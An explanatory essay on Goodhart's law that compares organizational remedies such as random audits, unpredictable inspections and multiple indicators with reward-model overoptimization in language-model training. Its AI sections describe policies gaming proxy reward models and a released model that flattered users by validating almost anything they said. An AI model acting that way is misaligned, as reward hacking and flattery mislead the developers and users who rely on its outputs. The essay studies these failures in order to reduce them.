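# Remedies for gamed measures: audits, changing indicators and supervisor judgement compared with reward-model ensembles, penalties and retraining

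## How a rewarded measure drifts from its goal, and what a remedy should change

Organizations often reward people on a number because the thing they want is slow, costly or impossible to count. A health service that wants healthier patients sets targets for waiting times. Similarly, AI developers training a language model, a program that writes text, want good answers but cannot have people judge millions of them, so they use a second program to score them. In both cases, the rewarded measure is a proxy for the true goal. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, pressure to improve the proxy makes it a less reliable guide to the goal. The law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with seeing the problem independently,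 and probably first.

A benefits office might pay its staff a bonus for every case they close. The true goal is that claimants get a correct decision and do not have to come back. A small bonus may work as the manager hopes, because staff stop neglecting files. As the bonus grows, staff have more reason to pick the easy files, split one claim into two, or close a file that the claimant will have to reopen next month. These are all forms of gaming, because they raise the proxy, the number of closed cases, by means that do not serve the true goal.

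A measure can drift from its goal even when staff are honest. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but Manheim points out that among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. Similarly, an office that promotes the staff who close the most files will promote some who just happened to get easy ones. Manheim also describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so grades them on how many they ask. Asking questions correlated with learning but didn't cause it, so the likely result is a great many questions that get in the way of learning.

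### From human comparisons to a score

For language models, the proxy is the output of a reward model. To build one, developers start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers and sample several answers from it for each of many prompts. People then rank the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed written instructions, ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

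The reward model is a language model adapted to output a single score for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it so that the scores account for people's choices between answers. The Bradley–Terry formula usually links scores to choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula as 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), which is the probability that a person prefers answer 1 when the two answers score r₁ and r₂. An answer with a one-point lead has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one with a two-point lead has an 88 percent chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. For every pair in the data, training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the actual choice.

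A trained reward model is useful because it can score answers that nobody has compared, but its problems also start with those answers. People can compare only a small fraction of all possible answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the method's weakness to the model having to generalize from so little feedback, which leads it to assign wrong values to text unlike the text it learned from.

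Developers can use the score in two ways to improve a model's answers. The model is called the policy, and it gives each possible answer a probability. In best-of-n, the developer draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy over thousands of small steps. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers a little more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point.

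Optimization pressure on the proxy is usually measured by the KL divergence between the final policy and the initial one. This is the average, over the final policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's final probability to its initial probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* considers a developer who keeps sampling until an answer falls in a chosen subset. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that a single sample falls in that subset, so accepting only the top 1 percent of answers gives a divergence of 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats for n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound. The true divergence can be much smaller, because if the initial policy nearly always writes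 the same answer, choosing the best of 100 samples hardly changes the output.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025 is an example of drift in a released product. The company withdrew it three days later because the model had begun to validate almost anything a user told it. According to *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course, a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the primary rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers had said that something felt off, but no evaluation tracked flattery.

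Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on fresh ones. An overoptimized policy gets better at the proxy even on fresh prompts, but the proxy no longer represents the goal.

### The distortion curve

The distortion curve plots the gap between the proxy and the true goal against optimization pressure. In the benefits office, the horizontal axis would be the bonus per case, and the gap would be the difference between the number of closures and the number of claims properly settled, with both on the same scale. For a policy, the horizontal axis is KL divergence or its square root.

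By 2020, researchers knew that performance on the true goal could rise and then fall as a policy was optimised harder against a measure. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes this in policies trained to write summaries under increasing pressure from a reward model. Human readers liked the summaries better at first, then worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. But each point on such a curve requires a great many human judgements, so it was impractical to collect enough points to find the curve's shape.

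Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the cost by leaving the humans out. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and declared its score to be the truth. This gold reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. On those labels they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with proxy and gold alike. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold score, with R set to zero at the start, they fitted two formulas:

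- for best-of-n, R = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the downturn was gentler, and b changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict its value at one size from its values at others.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. It still fit when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, which is a good reason to take it seriously. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near the origin, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. They kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

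Results on single prompts are much less regular than the averages. For the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 with a small proxy returned "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge.

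Later studies of remedies mostly borrow this design. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt it from openly available models before testing ensembles, and found the same qualitative pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from 2026, still cites the 2022 formulas for how the gap grows. Rafailov and colleagues tested the formulas without a separate reward model. They trained policies directly on preference pairs, had GPT-4 judge the output, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The hump-shaped curve is therefore well supported, but these results don't establish the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning formula.

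The 2022 experiment treated a gold model's scores as the truth, so it is unclear how far its results apply to human goals. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation is that labelers' choices can differ from what people actually want, a difference this design cannot detect. They add that reward models may resemble one another, so that a proxy tracks a gold model more closely than it would track a person. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that even with real labelers, a policy has an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process, and that evaluation by the same pool of labelers will not reveal those quirks.

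The 2022 study could not neatly fit the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for it. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. The data cannot support pressure beyond about log M nats. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold score with clean labels and about 95 percent with noisy ones, although plain log M did nearly as well for the smallest proxy. The implied returns to more data are small, since the 500-fold increase across that range raises the square root of log M by 40 percent. Here too, a model stands in for the true reward, and they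 leave a test with human preferences to future work.

### One curve worked through

Let a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, values chosen for illustration and not taken from any experiment. Suppose also that the proxy score rises by 1.2 points for each unit of d. Real proxy scores curve slightly, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for them, but a straight line is close enough here.

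| d | KL (nats) | n needed | Proxy score | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 3.60 | 0.75 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 4.80 | 0.00 | 4.80 |

The slope of the true score is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b) = 2. The height there is a²/(4b) = 1. Everything past d = 2 is overoptimization: the proxy doubles between d = 2 and d = 4 while the true score falls back to where it began. (With the reinforcement-learning formula the peak lies at log d = a/b − 1. For a = 1 and b = 0.5 that is d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats.)

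The gap in the table is 0.2d + 0.25d², and Gao and colleagues propose a different cause for each term. The linear term is what selection on noise would produce. If a proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real and half is noise. The proxy then overstates the improvement, but this can never make the true score fall. They attribute a fall mainly to the policy reaching answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, which the squared term represents. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

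KL divergence is a safe basis for comparing optimization only within one method. Reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and a policy can drift in ways that affect neither score. The comments on *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a web post presenting the 2022 results, explain the choice of KL mostly by its use in earlier work. An office has no such unit for pressure, and a bonus of ten pounds per case may be strong pressure in one team and weak in another.

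### What counts as flattening

A remedy is supposed to flatten the distortion curve, but people use that phrase for four different results. The gap between the proxy and the true goal may be smaller at the same pressure. It may grow more slowly as pressure rises. The true goal may peak at a higher pressure, so that more pressure is safe. Or the gap may be smaller only because the proxy, and with it the true goal, has improved less. Three changes to the worked curve show that a remedy can achieve one of these results without the others.

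| Change | True score at d = 2 | Gap at d = 2 | Growth of gap at d = 2 | Peak of true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.2 per unit | 1.00 at d = 2 |
| One early flaw repaired | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.2 per unit | 1.20 at d = 2 |
| All scores multiplied by 5/6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 per unit | 1.00 at d = 2 |
| Duller but sturdier proxy | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.0 per unit | 1.07 at d = 2.7 |

Repairing an early flaw removes one trick that the policy would have found by d = 1, which raises the true score by 0.2 from that point on. The answers improve and the gap shrinks, but the gap still widens as fast as before and the safe limit stays the same. An office gets a similar benefit if it stops its staff from counting a split claim twice but they still have other tricks.

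Multiplying every score by five sixths makes the gap smaller and slower to grow, but it changes no ranking, so best-of-n picks the same answers and nobody is better off. The scale of the scores therefore matters in any experiment that reports a gap. Gao and colleagues recentered and recalibrated their proxies before comparing them.

The sturdier proxy has a = 0.8 and b = 0.15, which makes it less sensitive to quality at first and harder to exploit later. At d = 2 it has the same true score and the same gap as the original, so anyone who compared them there might well conclude that it made no difference. At d = 3 its true score is 1.05, against 0.75 for the original. A later peak can also occur with a larger gap. If this proxy's score rose by 1.5 points per unit of d, the gap at d = 2 would be 2.0, wider than the original 1.4, but the true score would still peak later and higher. Something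 similar happened in the 2022 experiment. In a plot of gold score against proxy score, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap than best-of-n but reached a higher peak.

A remedy can also shrink the gap through less improvement, by stopping at d = 1 on the same curve. The gap drops from 1.40 to 0.45 and the true score from 1.00 to 0.75. This leaves a policy much better off if it would otherwise have reached d = 4, but worse off if it would have stopped at d = 2. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings.

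A remedy should therefore be judged first by the true score at the pressure that will actually apply, and then by the pressure at which that score peaks, because pressure tends to rise. The gap between the proxy and the true score also matters, because it measures how far a manager or developer who sees only the proxy will be misled. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the shortfall from optimizing a proxy instead of the gold reward depends on the proxy's mean squared error and on how weak the KL penalty is, which bears on how far better measurement can narrow the loss. The proof assumes that proxies err in no particular direction on average, whereas a count of closed cases is biased towards whatever closes fastest.

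Most studies of organizations compare people with and without a remedy at a single strength of incentive, and few measure a full curve. On the worked curve, this is like comparing the proxies only at d = 2, where the sturdier one looks worthless.

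## Random inspections and audits

An audit leaves the rewarded measure in place and checks some of the cases behind it by a slower, more trustworthy method. The manager of the benefits office can keep paying a bonus for each closed case while an experienced caseworker picks a few closed files at random every month and decides them again from scratch. Staff who closed a file wrongly on purpose lose the bonus or their job.

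A random sample also measures the gap between the proxy and the true goal. Suppose the caseworker rechecks 100 of the year's 5,000 closures and finds 12 wrong decisions. The manager can then estimate that about 12 percent of all closures are wrong, give or take 6 points, and can repeat the check after the next bonus increase. Developers collect new human labels partly for the same purpose. Most research on audits, though, is about whether people act differently when they know they might be checked.

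### When a check deters

In the standard theory, a person cheats when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If a caseworker gains £10 by falsely marking a case closed and the fine is £100, cheating pays on average as long as the chance of being fined is below 10 percent. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) traces this theory back at least to Becker and Stigler (1974).

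The chance of a fine is usually smaller than the audit rate, because the auditor has to pick the file, notice the fault and prove that it was deliberate, and somebody has to impose the fine. With an audit rate of 12 percent and proof in half of the audited cases, the chance of a fine is 6 percent, so the caseworker still gains an average of £4 per false closure. The penalty can be larger than the fine, because a person who loses a good job also loses the pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

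The gain from cheating grows with the incentive, so an audit moves the point on the distortion curve at which deliberate gaming begins. If a false closure carries an effective 12 percent chance of a £100 fine, it becomes profitable on average once it brings in more than £12. A manager who doubles the bonus from £10 to £20 without changing the audit may therefore lose all of the audit's deterrent effect at once. In practice, gaming would set in more gradually, because staff differ in their scruples and in how much they fear a fine. Deterrence also does not affect honest drift. A caseworker who happened to get the easy files has done nothing to deserve a fine, although a good auditor could tell the manager how easy the files were.

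### Announcing where the inspectors will be

Inspectors rarely have the budget to check everyone often enough. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses the policing of speeding drivers to work out whether inspectors in this position should reveal where they will look. Suppose each of 100 sites gains 10 by cheating and is fined 100 if caught, and an inspection always catches cheating. If six inspections are spread randomly across all the sites, each site faces a 6 percent risk and an expected fine of 6, which is less than the gain, so every site cheats. If the inspectors instead announce that they will visit only a specified 50 sites, the risk at those sites rises to 12 percent and the expected fine to 12, so those sites stop cheating. The other 50 know they won't be inspected and keep cheating.

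The announcement is essential, because if the inspectors chose the same 50 sites but kept the list secret, every site would estimate its risk at 6 percent and none would stop. The number of sites deterred also depends on how much the inspectors announce.

| Inspections per 100 sites | Equal risk at every site | Visits confined to an announced half | Exact sites named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
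| 6 | 0 | 50 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 50 | 9 |
| 12 | 100 | 50 | 12 |

Once the budget covers more than 10 percent of the sites, secrecy deters more cheating, because an equal risk is enough to deter every site, while naming a safe half lets that half cheat without risk. Naming the exact sites is the worst choice in every row except where an equal risk deters nobody. Secrecy can also deter more sites on a small budget if most of them have little to gain. Suppose 80 of the sites gain only 5 from cheating and the other 20 gain 10. A 6 percent risk at every site then deters the 80, while announcing which half could be inspected deters 50.

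Lazear applies the argument to school tests. Pupils who find learning difficult will study only if they know exactly what the test will contain, because a small chance that a given topic will come up doesn't justify the effort of learning it. Abler pupils learn more when the test's content is left vaguer. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) extends this sort of reasoning to police surveillance and shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance. In the example above, that would mean a 12 percent risk in half of the weeks, provided that people could tell when a crackdown was on.

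These calculations assume that people know the odds of being inspected and that cheating does not move to other sites. They would also fail if a site were certain not to be inspected the following week.

### Raising the audit rate

Olken tested the effect of a higher audit rate in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national program funded the roads, with a typical grant of about $8,800, more than a village's annual budget. Each project normally had about a 4 percent chance of an audit by a government agency. Olken raised the chance to 100 percent in a randomly chosen group of villages, and told officials about the change after they had fixed their budgets but before they bought materials. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

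To measure the missing money, a separate team of engineers dug ten holes in each finished road, measured the layers, and estimated what the road had really cost at local prices and wages. Olken also had four short test roads built to measure losses not caused by theft, such as sand blowing off the truck. The missing share of reported spending on the main items in the road was 27.7 percent without the extra audits and 19.2 percent when an audit was certain. Olken estimates that the audits cut the missing share by about eight percentage points on average, or some 30 percent of the original loss, although one way of analyzing the road data gave a drop of only 4.8 points, which could have been chance.

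The threat of an audit seems to have produced most of the effect. Auditors visited some villages during construction and others only after the engineers had finished measuring, and Olken found no significant difference between them. The savings came from using more material, since officials had been exaggerating quantities and barely inflating prices, which an outsider can easily check.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, which is hard to explain by the audit rate alone. The auditors' scores for administration matched the engineers' findings, so the auditors were not simply bribed. A village that scored one standard deviation better had 5.5 percentage points less missing. But most of what the auditors could report was bad paperwork. They found some fault in 90 percent of villages, such as a badly kept expenditure ledger (50 percent), irregular tendering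 (38 percent) or too few receipts (17 percent), and none of these proves theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted in any case. Voters may have imposed a stronger penalty, because only an estimated 6 percent of the money went missing in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

Olken's trial supports frequent audits but leaves open whether random ones work, because its audits were certain to happen. Brazil offers evidence on random audits. Since 2003 its federal comptroller has drawn municipalities in public lotteries and sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors to spend a week or two examining how each one used federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, put the average chance of selection at 1.3 percent per lottery. Over a mayor's term, the chance ranged by state from 8.6 percent in Minas Gerais to 26.4 percent in Rio de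 Janeiro.

Avis and colleagues compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with municipalities that had also been audited before, a difference decided by lottery. The previously audited municipalities committed about 8 percent fewer acts of corruption. Both groups had faced the same odds of an audit, so this figure measures the effect of what people learned from being audited. The effect of having the lottery at all could be larger or smaller. Mayors could not calculate their future risk exactly, because the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year, and an audit apparently made them think another was more likely or would have worse consequences. News of an audit had a similar effect nearby. In municipalities with AM radio, each additional audited neighbor was associated with a 7.5 percent drop in corruption, but the researchers found no such effect in places without local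 media.

An earlier audit also raised the likelihood of later police or court action by 20 percent. In the researchers' model of mayors' behavior, fear of legal costs accounts for 72 percent of the fall in corruption, but this figure depends on the model being right. The researchers had to count corruption from the auditors' own reports, so experienced mayors may only have got better at hiding it. They tested for this and found no support.

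A trial by Zamboni and Litschig tests the effect of audit risk more directly. As Avis and colleagues describe it, the comptroller told 120 Brazilian municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent, or about 1 percent for each added point of risk, compared with 0.3 percent in Indonesia. Perhaps the first few points of risk matter most because many officials have little to gain from corruption. But the two trials differ in country, penalties and how they count corruption, and each tested only one increase in risk, so neither can show how the effect changes as the risk rises.

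### Who picks and pays the auditor

Auditors have incentives too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly audit with readings from three visits. Under the usual arrangement, each plant hired its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average. This was less than a proper audit would have cost at most plants, so Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some readings and made up the results. Reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. When an independent agency measured the same pollutants at the same places, it found that 29 percent of the auditors' readings had falsely shown compliance.

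Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change how a random half of 473 plants were audited. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee high enough to cover the measurements. An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. Everybody knew the 20 percent figure, but the visits were unannounced. From the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how well the original readings agreed with the repeats.

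False reports of compliance were 80 percent less common under the new scheme than under the ordinary one. Many auditors worked under both schemes at the same time, and the same auditor reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from removing dishonest auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes hardest. Duflo and colleagues measured pollution in a separate survey about six months after the last audit, which makes Gujarat one of the few cases where researchers have tracked a better check's effect on the true goal.

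We cannot tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from independence, because random assignment, central pay, repeat readings and the accuracy bonus were tested together. Only weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that the bonus helped on its own. Copying just the cheapest part would be risky for a manager, because an auditor whom a plant cannot dismiss, but whose work nobody checks, could collect the higher fee without visiting the plant.

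Assignment by an outsider may not keep an auditor independent for long, either. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies firms in China that run air-monitoring stations in cities they did not choose and where they have no base. It reports that cities then sign other contracts with their assigned firm, and that air pollution drops clearly around the time of signing. The reform had no effect on such contracts for officials aged 58 or over, who have little chance of promotion. The paper interprets this pattern as cities winning over the people who measured their air. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be an auditor who hopes for a job from the team leader whose files are under review.

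### Checks that people can predict

Inspections on a predictable schedule show only what happens on inspection days. Under the US Clean Air Act, many places measure air quality every sixth day. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Polluters cut emissions just for the monitored days, especially when pollution was high and the city was at risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts.

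This pattern is unlikely to have a purely natural cause, since the weather does not run on a six-day cycle. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tend to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining. Monitoring on random days, one in six on average, would cost about as much in laboratory work as the fixed schedule, and no polluter could prepare for it. With the earlier figures, a gain of 10 and a fine of 100, a one-in-six risk would deter cheating every day, while a fixed cycle deters it on only one day in six.

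In 2003 the government assessed how quickly emergency departments in English hospitals dealt with patients by looking at a single week known in advance. A British Medical Association survey found that many departments had made temporary arrangements for that week, such as bringing in extra staff and canceling operations. Patients who came in that week did get quicker care, but the figure was a poor guide to how quickly departments dealt with patients during the rest of the year.

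The effect of predictable audits can fade even when people cannot pass them by changing what they do on a single day. Avis and colleagues contrast Brazil's audit lottery with Puerto Rico, where an earlier study found that audit reports released just before an election reduced municipal corruption temporarily, but the improvement faded in later rounds. They note that politicians in Brazil could not anticipate their audits. The two places differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that predictability explains the difference.

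Chile bans the sale of hake, a common food fish, for a month each year, but market vendors often sell it anyway. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2021) randomized the schedule and frequency of inspections and used mystery shoppers to check whether vendors still sold the fish. Inspections worked less well on a predictable schedule. More surprisingly, very frequent inspections also worked less well, because vendors learned how the inspectors worked and found ways around them, such as passing off fresh hake as stock frozen before the ban. The result on frequency goes against the simple deterrence condition, in which a higher inspection rate can only help. That condition does not account for what vendors learn from each visit. An information campaign aimed at shoppers was almost as cost-effective as the inspections.

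Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, studied checkpoints for drunk drivers in Rajasthan, India. Some police stations kept their checkpoint where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers, and others rotated it among three locations. Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The researchers estimated a model of how drivers learn and concluded that drivers found out where the checkpoints were and changed their routes.

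This differs from Lazear's case for concentrating a small budget on places that everybody knows about, because the cheats in his example cannot move between sites. If all 50 cheats at the announced sites could move to the unannounced half, the inspectors would deter nobody. A manager thinking of announcing an audit target should therefore consider how easily people can shift away from it. Telling one office that auditors will closely examine its closures this year may work well, because its staff can hardly close their files in another office. Announcing that auditors will look only at housing claims would be less sensible if a caseworker can record a housing claim under a different heading.

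Continuous measurement removes the need for an inspection schedule. *Informed Enforcement* studied China's introduction of real-time air monitors and found that officials took more action against local firms and targeted them better, and that total pollution fell. This works where an instrument can do the checking, but whoever controls the instrument could still abuse it. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou propose looking for such abuse in the United States by comparing monitor outages with the times when the same local government was forecasting bad air. If outages are random, they should not be more frequent at those times.

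The case for surprise inspections is stronger for hospitals, because no instrument can continuously measure whether they are treating people well. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) discussed the English health service, which at the time graded hospitals by published targets and star ratings. They argued that managers who know exactly what inspectors will measure, and when, can arrange to look good for the inspection, and they suggested less predictable assessment, including random visits. They acknowledged that this would reduce transparency. Managers can no longer know in advance what it takes to pass, and two equally good hospitals may get different verdicts because an inspector visited one of them on a bad night.

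Random audits can be unpredictable without having secret rules. Brazil's comptroller draws its lotteries in public, and in Gujarat every auditor knew that the agency would repeat 20 percent of the readings. In both cases the rules and the odds were open to anyone, and only the outcome of the draw was a surprise. This is much less secretive than hiding the formula for people's pay. A single random visit could still catch a hospital on a bad night, so an inspector would need to make several before drawing conclusions about it, and unannounced visits are expensive. Bevan and Hood based their proposal on how hospitals had gamed the existing targets, and did not include a trial of random visits.

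### What the auditor looks at

Even when audits are frequent, independent and unannounced, people may move their cheating to whatever the auditors don't examine. In the villages Olken studied, auditors inspected the accounts and the construction site but did not ask who had got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30 percent of households overall had such work. Olken leans towards favoritism as the explanation, partly because the audits did not significantly change the chance of a job for people with many other social ties. He calls the evidence "by no means definitive", however, and relatives might instead have been hired because they are more reliable workers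 when an official is nervous about quality.

Checkers' own interests also affect what they check. In a separate part of the experiment, Olken had hundreds of invitations sent out to the village meetings where officials account for the money, and attendance rose by about 40 percent. Missing wages fell by between 14 and 22 percentage points, but missing materials did not fall, and because materials make up most of a road's cost, total losses hardly changed. Villagers who had worked on the road had their own pay to defend, while the missing materials belonged to nobody in particular.

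In Brazil, similarly, earlier audits reduced corruption but had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed documents and poor storage of food and medical equipment. Courts and police punish corruption, but in the same data mismanagement did not lead to more legal action. Auditors can report a fault every time without changing it if there are no consequences.

*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) compares Chilean public bodies just above and just below a cutoff in the scoring rule that the national comptroller used to choose which bodies to audit. Those with the higher chance of an audit went on to buy less through competitive auctions and more through direct contracts with a supplier they had picked themselves. This change was unwelcome because the state prefers auctions, which make favoritism harder. Auctions have many more rules than direct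 contracts, so auditors following the comptroller's checklist had more to check and more chances to find a fault. Officials who wanted a clean report therefore had reason to avoid auctions.

The number of faults had itself become a proxy, and the officials responded to it as staff respond to any other target. Raising the audit rate or hiring more honest auditors would probably have increased the shift to direct contracts. The comptroller would have done better to scrutinize direct contracts at least as closely as auctions of the same value. Similarly, the benefits office would do better to have the auditor decide the claim again and compare the answers, because an auditor who only checks that every form is complete gives staff a reason to fill in forms rather than decide claims correctly.

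## Scoring on several indicators

A manager who knows what a measure leaves out can reward that too. The benefits office could pay for correct decisions as well as closed cases, and a developer could score an answer's accuracy separately from its tone. How much this helps depends on whether the new indicator measures neglected work or work that is already counted.

### Why one indicator draws effort away

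Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In their model, people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, and up to that amount they don't mind how they divide it. Take a caseworker who is content to work 35 hours a week and spends 20 of them closing files and 15 checking decisions, as her manager asks. The two tasks are equally tiring, so if the manager pays even a tiny bonus for closures, she moves all 35 hours to closing. If unchecked decisions are worthless, the office would have done better to pay a fixed salary, which is the other remedy in the model.

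Few real tasks replace each other so perfectly. In a more general version, ignoring measurement noise, the best bonus for the measured task is B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the worker's cost of effort and is the amount of unmeasured work she drops for each extra unit of measured work. If a unit of either task is worth £10 and each extra unit of closing displaces half a unit of checking, the best bonus is £5. If checking is worth £20 a unit instead, the best bonus is zero. The ratio can be negative, for instance if a well-checked file is quicker to close, and then the bonus should be more than £10.

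Measuring the second task therefore also makes it safer to reward the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for commercial buildings often reward punctual completion while contracts for home remodeling rarely do, even though delays can badly disrupt a household. Commercial buyers find it easier to specify and monitor quality, so they can pay for speed without sacrificing quality. Factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality closely too. These patterns fit the theory but have other possible explanations. Homeowners, for example, often change the design halfway through, which would void a completion clause.

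In the model, splitting the job works better when nobody can measure the second task. One worker takes the tasks that are easiest to measure and gets strong incentives, and another takes the rest. The benefits office could pay a bonus to a team that handles only simple renewals and a plain salary to the people who decide disputed claims.

### Distortion and noise

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Distortion is the misalignment between what a measure rewards and what serves the goal. Risk comes from noise, the part of the measure that the worker cannot control. A count of closed cases, for example, is very precise but badly distorted.

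Baker expressed distortion as the angle between two arrows. One arrow, d, has a coordinate for how much each task contributes to the goal, and the other, y, has a coordinate for how much each task raises the measure. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squares the cosine of this angle, which gives (d·y)² / ((d·d)(y·y)). In a simple model with no noise, this is the share of the best possible surplus (the value of the work minus its cost to the worker) that the manager can still obtain.

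Suppose closing files and deciding them correctly matter equally, so the goal's arrow is (1, 1). A bonus on closures alone has the arrow (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the goal's. The squared cosine of that angle is 0.5, so the office gets half of the possible surplus. Changing the size of the bonus changes the length of its arrow but not its direction.

The manager now adds a second indicator. It could be the number of correct decisions in a rechecked sample, which rises only when staff take more care. Another option is the number of decision letters sent, which depends only on how many cases are closed.

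| Rewarded indicators | Combined arrow | Surplus without noise | Surplus with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closures | (1, 0) | 50% | 25% |
| Closures and correct decisions | (1, 1) | 100% | 50% |
| Closures and correct decisions, the latter at half weight | (1, 0.5) | 90% | 45% |
| Closures and letters sent | (2, 0) | 50% | 33% |

In the last column, each indicator has independent noise, large enough to halve the surplus from using a single indicator. Covering the neglected task helps a great deal even at the wrong weight. Counting letters does not change the distortion, but it reduces the noise because errors in the two counts partly cancel. Ensembles of reward models have the same benefit, since they average several estimates of the same quantity.

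A duplicate indicator can also do harm. If the manager pays the old bonus on closures and the same again on letters, each closure earns the caseworker twice as much, which doubles the optimization pressure to close files. In this example, the caseworker closes twice as many files with four times the effort, and the surplus falls to zero.

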